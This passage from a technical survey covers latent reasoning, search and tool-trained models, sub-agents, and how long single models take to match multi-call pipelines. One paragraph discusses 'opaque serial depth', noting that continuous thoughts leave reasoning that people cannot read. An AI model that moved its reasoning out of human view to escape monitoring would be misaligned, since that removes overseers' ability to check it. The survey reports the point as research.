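| GSM8K, GPT-2 Small | 13% | 20% | 30% | 41% | 0.61 |
| GSM8K, GPT-2 Medium | 17% | 22% | 35% | 44% | 0.67 |
| GSM8K, Phi-3 3.8B | 28% | – | 31% | 74% | 0.07 |
| GSM8K, Mistral 7B | 38% | – | 51% | 68% | 0.43 |

On 9 × 9-digit multiplication, the trained model was about as accurate as one that wrote out its steps, and 11 times as fast. However, it spreads the calculation over many passes rather than doing it in one. It writes the answer, which has up to 18 digits, one digit at a time starting with the units, so each pass can use the digits already written, much as a person carries from one column to the next.

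A typical 9 × 9 multiplication problem has 246 tokens of written steps, while a GSM8K problem in this dataset has only about 24. The multiplication steps were easier to internalize despite their length, probably because every multiplication follows the same procedure and its partial products don't depend on one another, whereas the steps of a word problem often do. The training sets were also large, with 808,000 multiplication problems for each size and 378,000 word problems.

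Staged removal worked much better on GSM8K than System 2 distillation, which dropped all the steps at once and retained almost nothing. But even with staged removal, GPT-2 Small couldn't learn to do 11 × 11-digit multiplication without writing any steps. A version that still wrote some of them was more than 70% accurate and four times as fast as one that wrote them all.

Some theory supports removing reasoning steps gradually. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) analyses parity, the problem of determining whether the number of 1s in a set of bits is odd or even. The bits are combined in pairs, then the results are combined in pairs, and so on, and the training schedule removes one of these rounds at a time. Parity suits the method unusually well because the number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the number of bits.

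### Coconut passes vectors instead of words

When a model writes a token, it reduces a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers to a single choice from its vocabulary. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) removes this bottleneck with a method called Coconut, which feeds the final layer's vector back as the next input without turning it into a token. The paper calls each of these vectors a continuous thought. Training again proceeds in stages, each replacing another written step with one or more continuous thoughts.

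Coconut still runs many forward passes. Producing six continuous thoughts and then the first token of the answer takes about seven passes in sequence. The method therefore adds sequential depth in the same way as written reasoning. It saves the passes a model would spend on words that only complete a sentence, but nobody can read the continuous thoughts.

Hao and colleagues trained GPT-2 on ProsQA, logic puzzles that require finding a path through statements linking made-up concepts. The version that wrote out its reasoning often used links that didn't exist or followed a valid path to the wrong concept. Coconut was more accurate than written reasoning, and its accuracy rose as it used more continuous thoughts. Hao and colleagues suggest that a continuous thought can represent several possible next steps at once, so the model doesn't have to commit to one early. Continuous thoughts also improved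 accuracy on GSM8K, but they claim an advantage over written reasoning only for certain logic tasks.

CODI, a successor to Coconut, trains the model's hidden states to match those of a teacher that writes out its steps (*Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, 2026). The main Coconut experiments used a fixed number of continuous thoughts. Work by He and colleagues shows that a fixed number of thoughts has the same kind of limit as a single pass, so larger sequential problems would eventually require more thoughts.

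The number of passes also doesn't measure how much of the reasoning a person can follow. Redwood Research's *an operationalization of opaque serial depth* builds on a measure from Google DeepMind researchers, the longest chain of computation that doesn't pass through anything a person can interpret. If written tokens count as interpretable, an ordinary 12-layer model has an opaque depth of about 12 layers, however much it writes. With six continuous thoughts, the same model has an opaque depth of about 84 layers.

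### Two-hop questions

The shortest test of sequential reasoning without written steps is a question that requires two facts. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The model has to recall 1984, then use it to recall the United States.

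The model could also answer this question correctly without reasoning, because "Scarlett Johansson" and "United States" often occur in the same documents, or because the United States is a common answer. Suppose a model uses such shortcuts on a quarter of a test's questions and gets 90% of those right, then answers 10% of the rest correctly by combining facts. It scores 30%, three times its success rate on the questions without a shortcut. Yang and colleagues therefore excluded questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in training.

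*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) avoided the problem by fine-tuning models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on invented facts. The models couldn't combine two invented facts without writing out the intermediate one, which shows that learning two facts separately doesn't guarantee that a model can use them together. They could succeed when one fact was invented and the other was real. This success is evidence of two-step reasoning, because no training document could have linked the invented subject to the answer.

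These models have more than enough layers for two lookups, so a lack of depth can't be the main reason for the failures. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) attributes them to a mismatch in how different layers represent information. The intermediate answer appears partway through the network, and the later layers may not be able to use it as they would use the same name in the prompt. The paper proposes running the same layers repeatedly, so that the layers that performed the first lookup can also perform the second. Extra internal steps can also help. In *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained to reason in internal states came close to written reasoning on two-hop questions and answered faster.

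### Larger models and fixed-size tasks

The circuit results apply to problems that grow without limit, but many useful tasks have a maximum size. A chessboard always has 64 squares, and few household budgets need a hundred dependent calculations. For any fixed size, a large enough network could in principle store every answer, and much smaller networks can use patterns in the problem. GPT-2 Small's results on 9 × 9-digit multiplication would have been hard to predict from its 0% accuracy after training on answers alone.

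Newer and larger models solve more problems without written steps, but the improvement is uneven. When Deng and colleagues prompted OpenAI's models to answer GSM8K questions directly, GPT-3.5 scored 3% and GPT-4 scored 44%. On 4 × 4-digit multiplication, the scores were 2% and 4%. If GPT-4 had improved only by doing more sequential steps in its layers, its multiplication score should have risen more. Some of the gain on GSM8K may come from training on many similar word problems. GPT-4 scored 91% on GSM8K with written steps, so most of the gap between answering directly and writing out the steps remained.

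In the MATH-500 experiment, the largest model likewise solved the most problems without its reasoning, but removing the reasoning lowered scores by about the same number of points at every size. Larger models could solve more of the easy problems without written steps and used the steps to solve harder ones. All these models are small or old by 2026 standards, so their scores don't show how much the strongest current models can do without written steps.

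The theory also helps identify which pipelines a single pass could absorb. He and colleagues prove that a pipeline with a fixed number of forward passes is itself a fixed-depth circuit, so a network with enough layers and width could do the same work in one pass if training found the right weights. This doesn't apply to a pipeline that needs more dependent steps as its problems grow, such as one that follows n notes in sequence. A tester can check for this by making the same task longer. If a model answers directly with high accuracy at 10 steps but drops to guessing at 50, its score on the short version is weak evidence of how it will do on the long one.

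## Tools and sub-agents: what a model learns to direct and what stays outside it

More layers or more written steps give a model more room to calculate, but many pipelines also bring in information from outside the model. A search engine returns a page the model has never seen, and a compiler reports whether a program runs. Training can teach the model when to call a tool, what to send it and what to do with the result, but the tool's own information or computation usually stays outside the weights.

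### Search-R1: learning to use a search engine

In the simplest search pipeline, retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program searches once with the user's question and puts the results in the prompt. This works poorly when a later search depends on an earlier result, as in a question about the birthplace of a film's director. Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Search-R1*, used reinforcement learning to teach models to run their own searches. An attempt at a question goes like this:

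1. The prompt tells the model to reason first, then write either a search query or a final answer, each inside its own pair of markers.
2. When the model finishes a query, the program pauses it, sends the query to a search engine and inserts the top three passages into the text.
3. The model continues with the passages in view and may search again. The program ends the attempt when the model answers or reaches a limit on the number of actions.
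4. The program compares the answer with an answer key. An exact match earns a reward of 1, and anything else earns 0.
5. PPO uses these rewards to update the model.

The inserted passages need special treatment because the model didn't write them. If the model writes 60 tokens and the search engine adds 450, ordinary training would spend 88% of its terms on changing how likely the model is to produce the search engine's text. Search-R1 therefore masks those tokens. Leaving out PPO's limits on the size of each update, training raises

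Σ I_t · A_t · log p(y_t) / Σ I_t,

where A_t is the advantage of token y_t, and I_t is 1 for the model's tokens and 0 for retrieved ones. The model still reads the passages, so they affect what it writes next. With the mask, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model averaged 43.1% on seven question-answering benchmarks. Without it, the average was 34.3%.

| System (7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5) | Who decides when to search | Average score |
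|---|---|---|
| Direct answer, untrained | No search | 18.1% |
| Reinforcement learning without search | No search | 27.6% |
| Prompted loop of reasoning and search (IRCoT) | A fixed procedure | 23.9% |
| RAG | The program, once | 30.4% |
| Search-R1 | The model | 43.1% |

The prompted loop did worse than a single fixed search, so repeated searching was not enough. Search-R1 was trained on questions from only two of the benchmarks, but it averaged 42.1% on the other five, compared with 29.6% for RAG, so the skill carried over to new sets of questions. The improvement was largest on questions that require linking several facts. On Bamboogle, a set of such questions, the score rose from 20.8% with RAG to 43.2% with Search-R1, while on the trivia set TriviaQA it rose from 58.5% to 63.8%.

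Some of the gain over RAG comes from training in general, since reinforcement learning without search added 9.5 points to direct answering. *SIPO* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides a cleaner comparison. It tests Qwen3-4B in ReAct, a prompted loop of thinking, calling a tool and reading the result, then trains it with GRPO. The model's average rose from 30.0% to 46.0% on questions that link several facts and from 41.3% to 55.0% on single-fact questions. These figures are slightly inflated because *SIPO* reports whichever saved version of the model had the best average on the test.

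Neither method needs examples of good searches to imitate. In *ReSearch*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025) independently trained models to search without labelled reasoning steps. Training is resource-intensive because the practice runs call a real search tool thousands of times. Ji and colleagues' tree-based training uses fewer resources, and with a 3-billion-parameter model it beat independent sampling on a quarter of the budget.

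### Knowing when not to search

A good search policy also depends on what the model already knows. Searching for a fact it can recall wastes a call, while relying on a half-remembered one risks an error. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2026) found in *Same Trajectory, Different Knowledge* that a common form of teacher feedback in on-policy distillation can discourage searches the student needs, because a teacher that already has the fact tends to give a lower probability to searching for it. Giving the teacher the fact lowered the teacher's score for 251 of 396 searches that had helped the student answer correctly.

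Their remedy estimates whether the student could have supplied the fact itself. Before a search, the student makes 32 guesses without looking anything up, and a calibration curve turns its confidence into an estimated chance k of being right. The teacher then scores the student's action twice, once with the fact in its prompt and once with an instruction to look for evidence. The correction to the usual reward signal is

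k · z_fact + (1 − k) · z_evidence,

where each z measures how much that prompt changes the teacher's opinion of the action. Suppose the fact lowers the score of a search by 0.5 and the instruction raises it by 0.4. If k is 0.9, the correction is −0.41 and training discourages the search. If k is 0.2, it is +0.22 and training encourages it.

A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 48.0%, compared with 39.6% for Search-R1 in the same comparison and 47.2% for EviSD, the closest earlier method. It made 7% fewer searches than EviSD on single-fact questions, though still about two per question, and 3% more on questions that link facts.

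Training a model to make better decisions can't fix every failed search. *Erase to Improve* (Wang, An et al., 2025) distinguishes three problems: bad queries, missing evidence and faulty reasoning about the evidence. Training can directly address the first and third. But a sensible query can still return irrelevant pages, and if no available page contains the fact, even a better-trained model can only search elsewhere or report that it can't answer.

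### One model in several roles

Many pipelines assign planning, searching and checking to separate model calls. In *Chain-of-Agents*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained a single model to switch between these roles. Their teacher was OAgents, a hand-built multi-agent system. For each task, they recorded which agent acted at each point, its reasoning and the results it got back, then joined these records into one sequence. As in agent-debate distillation, the student learns from a written record of several agents, but this record also contains real tool results, which the researchers masked.

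The experimenters kept successful runs with at least five interactions and gave more weight to runs in which a check exposed an error that the agents then corrected. They trained the web-searching models on about 16,400 records of these runs. They then applied reinforcement learning, using another model to judge the final answers. For this stage, they dropped questions that a 72-billion-parameter model could answer without tools in more than 30% of its attempts, so that the student had to practise using tools.

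On 103 text-only questions from GAIA, a test of research and tool use, Qwen2.5-32B scored 6.8% without tools. The trained version scored 50.5% after imitation and 55.3% after reinforcement learning. OAgents, the teacher, scored 58.3% with GPT-4.1, which is only about three more correct answers. The teacher and student started from different models, so we can't calculate a retained gain from these scores. *Chain-of-Agents* reports using 84.6% fewer tokens than traditional multi-agent systems, because separate agents no longer pass long messages to one another.

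It is less clear that the roles themselves help. WebSailor, which started from the same Qwen model but used an ordinary loop of thinking and tool calls, scored 53.2%, about two questions behind the role-playing model. On the seven question-answering benchmarks, the 7-billion-parameter role-playing model averaged 45.2% and Search-R1 averaged 43.1%. But a language model judged the role-playing model's answers, while Search-R1's score counts only exact matches, so the difference may come from more lenient marking.

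An outside pipeline can still improve the trained model. According to the code release for OPPO's *Agent Foundation Models*, at least one of three attempts was right on 69.9% of the GAIA questions. The method for selecting one of the three answers reached only 57.3%, so it missed most of the possible gain. Each attempt also depends on a search engine, a page reader, a place to run code, and a program that recognises the model's commands and inserts the results.

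A developer can instead train only the part that searches. The survey *Adaptation of Agentic AI* (2025) describes s3, a small search agent that gathers documents for a larger model whose weights never change. The agent's reward is the larger model's accuracy with those documents minus its accuracy with ordinary retrieval. The small model's weights learn how to search, but the pipeline still has two models.

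### Trained sub-agents

The main model in Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, learned to create sub-agents, just as Search-R1 learned to write queries. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), Moonshot trained this model, called the orchestrator, with reinforcement learning. Moonshot reports runs with up to 100 sub-agents and 1,500 coordinated steps for K2.5, and up to 300 sub-agents and 4,000 steps for the later K2.6.

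Starting many agents is useful only if they work at the same time on separate parts of the task. Moonshot therefore counts critical steps, which are the steps on the slowest path through the run. If the orchestrator takes 5 steps and starts three sub-agents that take 20, 25 and 30, the run has 80 steps in total but only 35 critical ones. If one sub-agent instead takes 73 steps and the other two take one each, the total is still 80 but the critical count is 78. Counting this way discourages the orchestrator from creating sub-agents that contribute almost nothing.

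Moonshot has not published enough about its data and comparisons for others to reproduce the training. The figures of 100 and 300 sub-agents give the scale of a run, not how much training improved on a prompted orchestrator. Other products offer sub-agents, including Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, but that doesn't show that their models learned to delegate through training. The survey found no other company in its sample that had explicitly disclosed training an orchestrator with reinforcement learning.

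Training of this kind can make a system more dependent on outside code. That code has to start each sub-agent, give it a subtask and tools, run the sub-agents in parallel and return their results. A single task may now take thousands of model calls.

### Facts that are too new or too numerous

Training cannot teach a model facts that do not exist yet. A search tool can supply them later, because its operator can update the documents without changing the model's weights. Search-R1 used a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, and a newer copy would let the same model find newer facts.

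The learned decision about when to search can become outdated, though. A model may learn to answer from memory when its confidence is high, because doing so gave correct answers to the training questions. If a company later changes its chief executive, the model may skip the search and name the person who held the job when training ended.

Old facts can also be too numerous to store. Houliston, Odonnat and colleagues analysed this in *Provable Benefits of In-Tool Learning for Large Language Models* (2025), and a counting argument shows why there must be a limit. A model with P parameters of b bits each has at most 2^(bP) possible settings. If N unrelated facts can each take V equally likely values, there are V^N possible collections of facts. To store any such collection exactly, the model needs

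b · P ≥ N · log₂ V.

A model with a billion parameters, each storing 2 usable bits, can memorise at most 200 million facts if each fact has about 1,000 possible values (10 bits). A model that looks facts up only has to write the right query and copy the result, and Houliston and colleagues proved that a small transformer can do this for any number of facts. In their controlled experiments, models trained to use a lookup tool consistently outperformed models trained to memorise.

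The limit applies to unrelated facts. If questions follow a rule, a model can answer far more of them than it could store. GPT-2 Small, for example, learned to multiply two 9-digit numbers, a task with nearly 10^18 possible problems. Names, dates and measurements have much less structure to exploit.

Results on BrowseComp, a set of questions about obscure facts, fit this account. In the comparison in *Chain-of-Agents*, DeepSeek-R1 answered 2.0% of them without tools, while the 32-billion-parameter student, about a twentieth its size, answered 11.1% with tools. The test's designers chose questions that are hard to answer from memory or a quick search, so the gap would be smaller on common facts. Memory is more useful on easier questions, where Search-R1's control model, trained without search, came within three points of RAG.

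### Long exact calculations

A single pass through a model has too few layers for some calculations. Writing out the steps removes that limit, but only if the model can write all of them. A calculation that repeats a simple operation a million times would take 10 million tokens at ten tokens per operation. If each operation is right 99.999% of the time and errors are independent, the chance of no error is 0.99999^1,000,000, or about 0.005%. If the model instead writes a program for the same calculation, it may need only 50 tokens, and a computer runs the loop exactly.

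Lin and Xu formalized this in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning* (2025), proving that a code tool strictly enlarges the set of solutions available to a model. A text-only model may assign so little probability to the exact result of a long calculation that the result never appears in practice, so reinforcement learning can't reward it. With the tool, the model only has to write a short program, and the tool supplies the result with certainty. Even when a text-only solution exists, it may be too long for any realistic token limit.

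Their experiments compared a tool-using model with a text-only one on competition mathematics. The tool-using model had the higher pass@k, including on problems that depend more on an idea than on heavy computation, where it could use code to test small cases and look for patterns. This differs from the narrowing that Yue and colleagues found at large k, because the tool lets the model run code, which the text-only model could not do.

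Training can put the decision to write code into a model's weights, as it did when o3 began writing brute-force programs to check its answers. It can also teach the model to do a fixed kind of calculation without a tool, such as multiplication up to a certain length. An interpreter is harder to replace because it runs whatever program the model writes, including programs unlike any in the training data.

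### When the model needs an outside check

A model can review its own answer without a tool, but the review may do harm. Suppose the model is right with probability a, repairs a fraction f of its wrong answers when it reviews them, and spoils a fraction s of its right ones. Accuracy changes by

(1 − a) · f − a · s.

If a model answers 90% of questions correctly (a = 0.9), and reviewing its answers corrects 20% of the wrong ones (f = 0.2) but spoils 5% of the right ones (s = 0.05), then the review corrects 2 answers in 100 and spoils 4.5. Accuracy falls from 90% to 87.5%. If an outside check reliably identified the wrong answers, the model could revise only those, and accuracy would rise to 92%.

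*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023) found this problem in GPT-4. Its accuracy on GSM8K fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round of self-review and to 89.0% after two. Self-correction helped when the experimenters used the answer key to stop the model from changing correct answers. However, these models were only prompted to self-correct, and training can improve a model's judgment.

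DeepSeek trained DeepSeekMath-V2, released in November 2025, to judge its own proofs. Mathematicians first graded a set of proofs as correct (1), mostly sound with gaps (0.5) or wrong (0), and a verifier model learned to predict the grades and list the faults. The verifier could predict the right grade while inventing faults, so DeepSeek trained another model to check whether the listed faults were real. DeepSeek then used the verifier to reward a proof-writing model, which had to submit each proof with an assessment of it.

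The proof's grade counted for 76% of the reward and the quality of the model's self-assessment for 24%. A wrong proof could therefore earn 0.24 if the model honestly graded it 0, but nothing if the model presented it as perfect. This gave the model a reason to find its own mistakes and correct them before submitting.

Self-verification moves some of the mathematicians' judgment into the weights, but DeepSeek's best results still used a large pipeline. For hard problems, the model started with 64 proofs, checked each one 64 times and revised the best, for up to 16 rounds. With this kind of extra computation, it scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition. A proof that passes all 64 checks can still be wrong, because the same model runs every check and can miss the same error each time.

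A formal proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof only if each step follows from the rules, however convincing the text sounds. It doesn't check whether the formal statement matches the intended question. Unit tests provide weaker evidence because they cover only some inputs, but their results come from running the program. A model can learn to predict those results, often correctly, but only running the program will reveal when a prediction is wrong.

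### AlphaEvolve and the next discovery

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, introduced in May 2025, relies on outside checks to find new algorithms. A person supplies a starting program and an evaluator, which is code that scores each candidate program. The system shows Gemini models some of the better programs found so far and asks them for changes. It runs each new program through the evaluator, stores the result and repeats. The models' weights stay the same, and the improvement accumulates in the stored programs.

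DeepMind's AlphaEvolve search found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than applying Volker Strassen's 1969 method twice. Like Strassen's method, it can be applied repeatedly to multiply larger matrices. Nobody could have trained a model on this method before the search, because nobody had it. DeepMind has since published it, so a later model can learn it from the text and write it down in a single call.

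That later model would have learned the result of the search, but not necessarily how to make the next discovery. Finding a method with 47 multiplications, if one exists, would require new candidates and a way to check them. Training on past discoveries may improve the candidates and shorten the search. But testing a model only on the published method can't show whether it could have found that method itself or only memorised it.

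*Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) trains the model during the search. The method, TTT-Discover, gives an open model a single problem, scores the model's attempts with an evaluator and updates its weights by reinforcement learning before it tries again. Later attempts can start from the best solutions so far. On Paul Erdős's problem about how much two sets of numbers must overlap, TTT-Discover lowered the best known upper bound from AlphaEvolve's 0.380924 to 0.380876.

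Ordinary reinforcement learning raises the average reward, which is the wrong goal for making a discovery. A model that scores 0.9 on every attempt has a higher average than one that scores 1.0 once and 0.5 on the other 999 attempts, but only the second finds the best solution. TTT-Discover therefore gives extra weight to the highest-scoring attempts. Yuksekgonul and colleagues designed it to solve the problem at hand, not to produce a model that does well on others. It repeats the search and training for each new problem, which they say costs a few hundred dollars.

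## How long single models take to match pipelines

In 2022, DeepMind's AlphaCode wrote up to a million programs per problem to reach the level of an average contestant on Codeforces. About two and a half years later, in September 2024, OpenAI's o1-preview had a slightly higher rating with at most ten submissions per problem. Few other comparisons are as clean, and some well-known ones actually compare two pipelines.

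### What makes a lag fair

A lag is meaningful only under certain conditions:

- Both systems face the same problems, or equally hard ones, and neither saw them in training.
- The success rule is the same, including the number of submissions and the time allowed.
- The developers state how much computation each system used.
- The later system makes a single call, or a stated small number of them.

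Small tests also make it harder to tell when a single model first matched a pipeline. A score of 74% on 100 puzzles has a standard error of about 4.4 percentage points, so a later model that scores 70% may be just as good.

Testers run these comparisons irregularly, so a model may have been able to match a pipeline months before anyone checked. The observed lag is therefore an upper limit on the true lag. If no single model has matched a pipeline yet, the time since the pipeline's result was reported is a lower limit.

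### Competitive programming

*Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) describes a pipeline much like the one OpenAI later built for o1-ioi. The pipeline ran each generated program on the example tests in the problem statement and discarded those that failed, about 99% of them. It grouped the remaining programs by their outputs on extra inputs and submitted up to ten, starting with the largest groups. Over ten Codeforces contests from December 2021, AlphaCode's average rank was in the top 54.3%, and its estimated rating was 1238.

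*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* rates OpenAI's models on the same scale. GPT-4o, which does not write long reasoning, scored 808, o1-preview 1258 and o1 1673. OpenAI first published these figures in September 2024 and said that its simulated contests allowed ten submissions per problem, the same limit as AlphaCode's. The contests were different from AlphaCode's and took place after the models' training data ended.

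It is harder to date when a single model matched the next pipeline, AlphaCode 2. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaCode 2 Technical Report* (2023), the system again sampled a million programs per problem. It solved 43% of 77 problems, compared with 25% for the original AlphaCode, and did better than an estimated 85% of contestants. Nine months later, OpenAI put o1 at the 89th percentile, but percentiles depend on who is counted. AlphaCode's developers placed a rating of 1238 in the top 28% of recently active users, while OpenAI placed 1258 at only the 62nd percentile. Google DeepMind also ranked AlphaCode 2 near the border between two Codeforces classes, which is at a rating of 1900, well above o1's. By rating, the first clear match was o3, which OpenAI announced in December 2024 and rated at 2724. The lag was therefore between 9 and 12 months.

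AlphaCode 2 needed only about 100 samples to equal AlphaCode's result with a million, a 10,000-fold drop in 21 months. Ordinary single models were still far behind at that point. Testers who track the number of samples needed can see a match approaching, whereas they can measure the lag only after the match has happened.

### Puzzles: ARC-AGI and the Game of 24

Each ARC-AGI puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. In June 2024, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had GPT-4o write about 8,000 Python programs per puzzle and picked the ones that best reproduced these pairs. This solved 50% of the public evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, the first version of the test.

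In December 2024, ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, reported that an early version of o3 scored 75.7% with six samples per puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024. The version that OpenAI released in April 2025 scored 53% at its medium setting without this repeated sampling. The lag is six months if the six-sample result counts as a match, and ten months if it doesn't. Both estimates of the lag are rough, because ARC Prize tested o3 on a different, semi-private set of puzzles, and the early o3 had trained on some of the published training puzzles.

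On the harder ARC-AGI-2, Johan Land's pipeline scored 72.9% in February 2026, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.5% in July. A single model therefore took at most five months to match the pipeline. Sol's score is so much higher that an earlier model could have passed 72.9% first.

In the Game of 24, the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. In *Tree of Thoughts*, Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 propose possible next steps, judge whether each could still lead to 24, and keep the best five at each step. This search solved 74% of 100 fairly hard puzzles, while a single chain of thought solved 4%. About 60% of the chains went wrong in the first step. The search made about 280 model calls per puzzle, with four calls for each of about 70 positions, according to *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023).

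Parashar, Olson and colleagues later tested o1 and o1-mini on the game with a plain prompt in *Inference-Time Computations for LLM Reasoning and Planning* (2025), which is the right set-up for a single-call test. But a high score on the original puzzles would be hard to interpret, because Yao and colleagues took them from a public website with only 1,362 games and put records of the pipeline's solutions online, so a newer model may have seen the answers. A different target number would make a better test. Researchers still build pipelines for this game, and *Caterpillar of Thoughts* (2026) reports a score of 81% with about 15,300 tokens per puzzle.

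### Olympiad mathematics

In July 2024, two Google DeepMind systems together scored 28 of 42 points on the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) problems, one point short of gold. AlphaProof searched for proofs in the formal language Lean, after people had translated the problems into Lean by hand. AlphaGeometry 2 combined a language model with a symbolic engine that derives geometric facts. According to *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2*, AlphaGeometry 2 solved 84% of IMO geometry problems from the previous 25 years, up from 54% for its predecessor. The systems took up to three days to solve some of the 2024 problems.

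A year later, Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think and an experimental OpenAI model each scored 35 points. They read the problems and wrote the proofs in ordinary language, within the 4.5 hours that contestants get for each session. They did not need the earlier system's translators, formal language or separate geometry engine. But Google says Deep Think explores several lines of reasoning in parallel before it answers, so the 12 months between the results do not show how long a single call took to match the pipeline. OpenAI did not say how many samples its model used.

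A later comparison suggests that the parallel work mattered. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists scores, mostly taken from a public leaderboard in March 2026, on 30 advanced olympiad-style proof problems. The Deep Think version that won gold scored 65.7%. The ordinary Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 Thinking, both released months after the gold medal, scored about half that, at 30.0% and 35.7%.

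### The cases side by side

| Test | Pipeline: date, score, samples per task | Later system: date, score, samples per task | Lag | Comparability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codeforces | AlphaCode, March 2022: rating 1238, up to 1,000,000 | o1-preview, September 2024: rating 1258, up to 10 submissions | 30 months | Good: same scale and submission limit, but different contests |
| Game of 24 | Tree of Thoughts, May 2023: 74%, about 280 calls | None counted | Not established | Poor: puzzles and solutions are public |
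| Codeforces | AlphaCode 2, December 2023: 85th percentile, 1,000,000 | o1, September 2024: 89th percentile, up to 10 submissions; o3, December 2024: rating 2724 | 9–12 months | Fair: percentiles come from different groups |
| ARC-AGI-1 | Greenblatt, June 2024: 50%, about 8,000 | Early o3, December 2024: 75.7%, 6; released o3, April 2025: 53%, no outside sampling | 6–10 months | Fair: different sets of puzzles |
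| IMO | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, July 2024: 28/42, up to three days of search | Deep Think and an OpenAI model, July 2025: 35/42, number unknown | 12 months | Poor: different problems, and at least one later system works in parallel |
| IOI 2024 | o1-ioi, September 2024: 213/600, 10,000 per subtask | o3, February 2025: 395.64/600, 1,024 | 5 months | Good on problems and rules, but o3 was not limited to one call |
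| IOI 2025 | gpt-oss-120b, October 2025: 332/600, 50 per subtask | GLM-5.2, by August 2026: 396/600, 1 | At most 10 months | Fair: same problems, but public before the later test |
| IOI 2025 | gpt-oss-120b, October 2025: 447/600, 5,000 per subtask | No open model tested; GLM-5.2 came closest | Over 10 months | Still unmatched |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Johan Land, February 2026: 72.9%, many calls | GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026: 92.5%, internal sampling unknown | At most 5 months | Fair |

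The lags appear to shrink over time, but part of the trend is an artefact, because newer pipelines have had less time to be matched. By October 2026, AlphaCode had been out for more than four years, but a pipeline from February 2026 had been out for only eight months and could not have shown a longer lag than that. If its true lag is two years, it will be missing from the list of matches until 2028.

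### Pipelines that are still ahead

The last olympiad row comes from *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (Samadi, Ficek and colleagues, 2025). The pipeline used gpt-oss-120b, whose weights anyone can download, to write 5,000 programs for each subtask of the 2025 programming olympiad. It grouped programs that behaved alike, had the model compare representatives of the groups in pairs, and submitted up to 50 programs per problem, favoring the groups that won most often. It scored 446.75 points, just above the gold-medal line of 438.3. Submitting random programs from the same pool scored 300.10, so selection added nearly 150 points.

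Smaller models later needed fewer samples, but still far more than one. Nemotron-Cascade 2, a 30-billion-parameter model, scored 439.28 in 2026 with up to 2,000 generations. In *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026) tested ten models with a single program per problem. GLM-5.2 did best, averaging 396 points, 42 below the gold threshold. That is about three-quarters of the way from gpt-oss-120b's single-program score of 244 to the full pipeline's score on the same six problems.

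Ficek and colleagues also ran their own system, Ultra-CC, unofficially during the 2026 olympiad, before the problems were public. It scored 535.4 of 600 points, against 498.27 for the best human contestant. The system wrote about 1,800 programs per problem in five rounds, and after each round the model received feedback on which subtasks its submissions had solved.

They still valued extra samples enough to accept a weaker single model so that they could run a larger pipeline. They stored the model's weights less precisely, which let it write 3.7 times as fast but lowered its single-program score on the 2025 problems from 59.4% to 52.8%.

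Closed models may be closer to matching pipelines. The Decoder reports that a general-purpose OpenAI reasoning model won gold at the 2025 programming olympiad, finishing behind only 5 of 330 human contestants. But Samadi and colleagues note that OpenAI did not disclose the computation used or the selection procedure, so we can't tell from the result whether a single call was enough.

A newer model that matches an old pipeline with a single call can still improve when it is run in a pipeline itself. On the 2025 problems, an earlier version of Ultra-CC scored 304 points with one program per problem and 502 with five rounds of search and feedback.

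### Benchmarks that can't date a match

On ARC-AGI-3, whether a model matches an earlier pipeline can depend on the harness. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, September 2026) reports two scores for GPT-6 Astra from the same day: 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9% with one that uses OpenAI's features for managing the model's context. If an earlier pipeline had scored 80%, Astra would match it only with the second harness.

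SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software repairs, is also weak evidence, but for different reasons. OpenAI audited 138 of the problems in February 2026 and found that at least 59.4% of them, about 82 problems or 16% of the full set, had tests that reject correct solutions. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, so a rising score may reflect better knowledge of what the faulty tests expect. The scaffolds also changed over time. OpenAI ran o1-preview in an outside scaffold called Agentless because it had not trained the model to use tools.

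FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, launched in July 2025 with 50 problems, and the best score was about 5%. Epoch AI (June 2026), in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, replaced the original 50 with a corrected set of 43 after a review found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the new set in September 2026. Models clearly improved a great deal, but we can't measure a lag from these two scores because they come from different problem sets.

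### What caused the matches

None of the matches in the table shows a model learning from the pipeline it caught up with. OpenAI, for instance, has not reported training o1 on AlphaCode's output. The clearest evidence of distillation comes from a smaller model, Nano-CC, in the work of Ficek and colleagues:

| Version of Nano-CC | IOI 2025, one sample | IOI 2025, 200 samples with perfect selection |
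|---|---|---|
| Before training | 130 | 272 |
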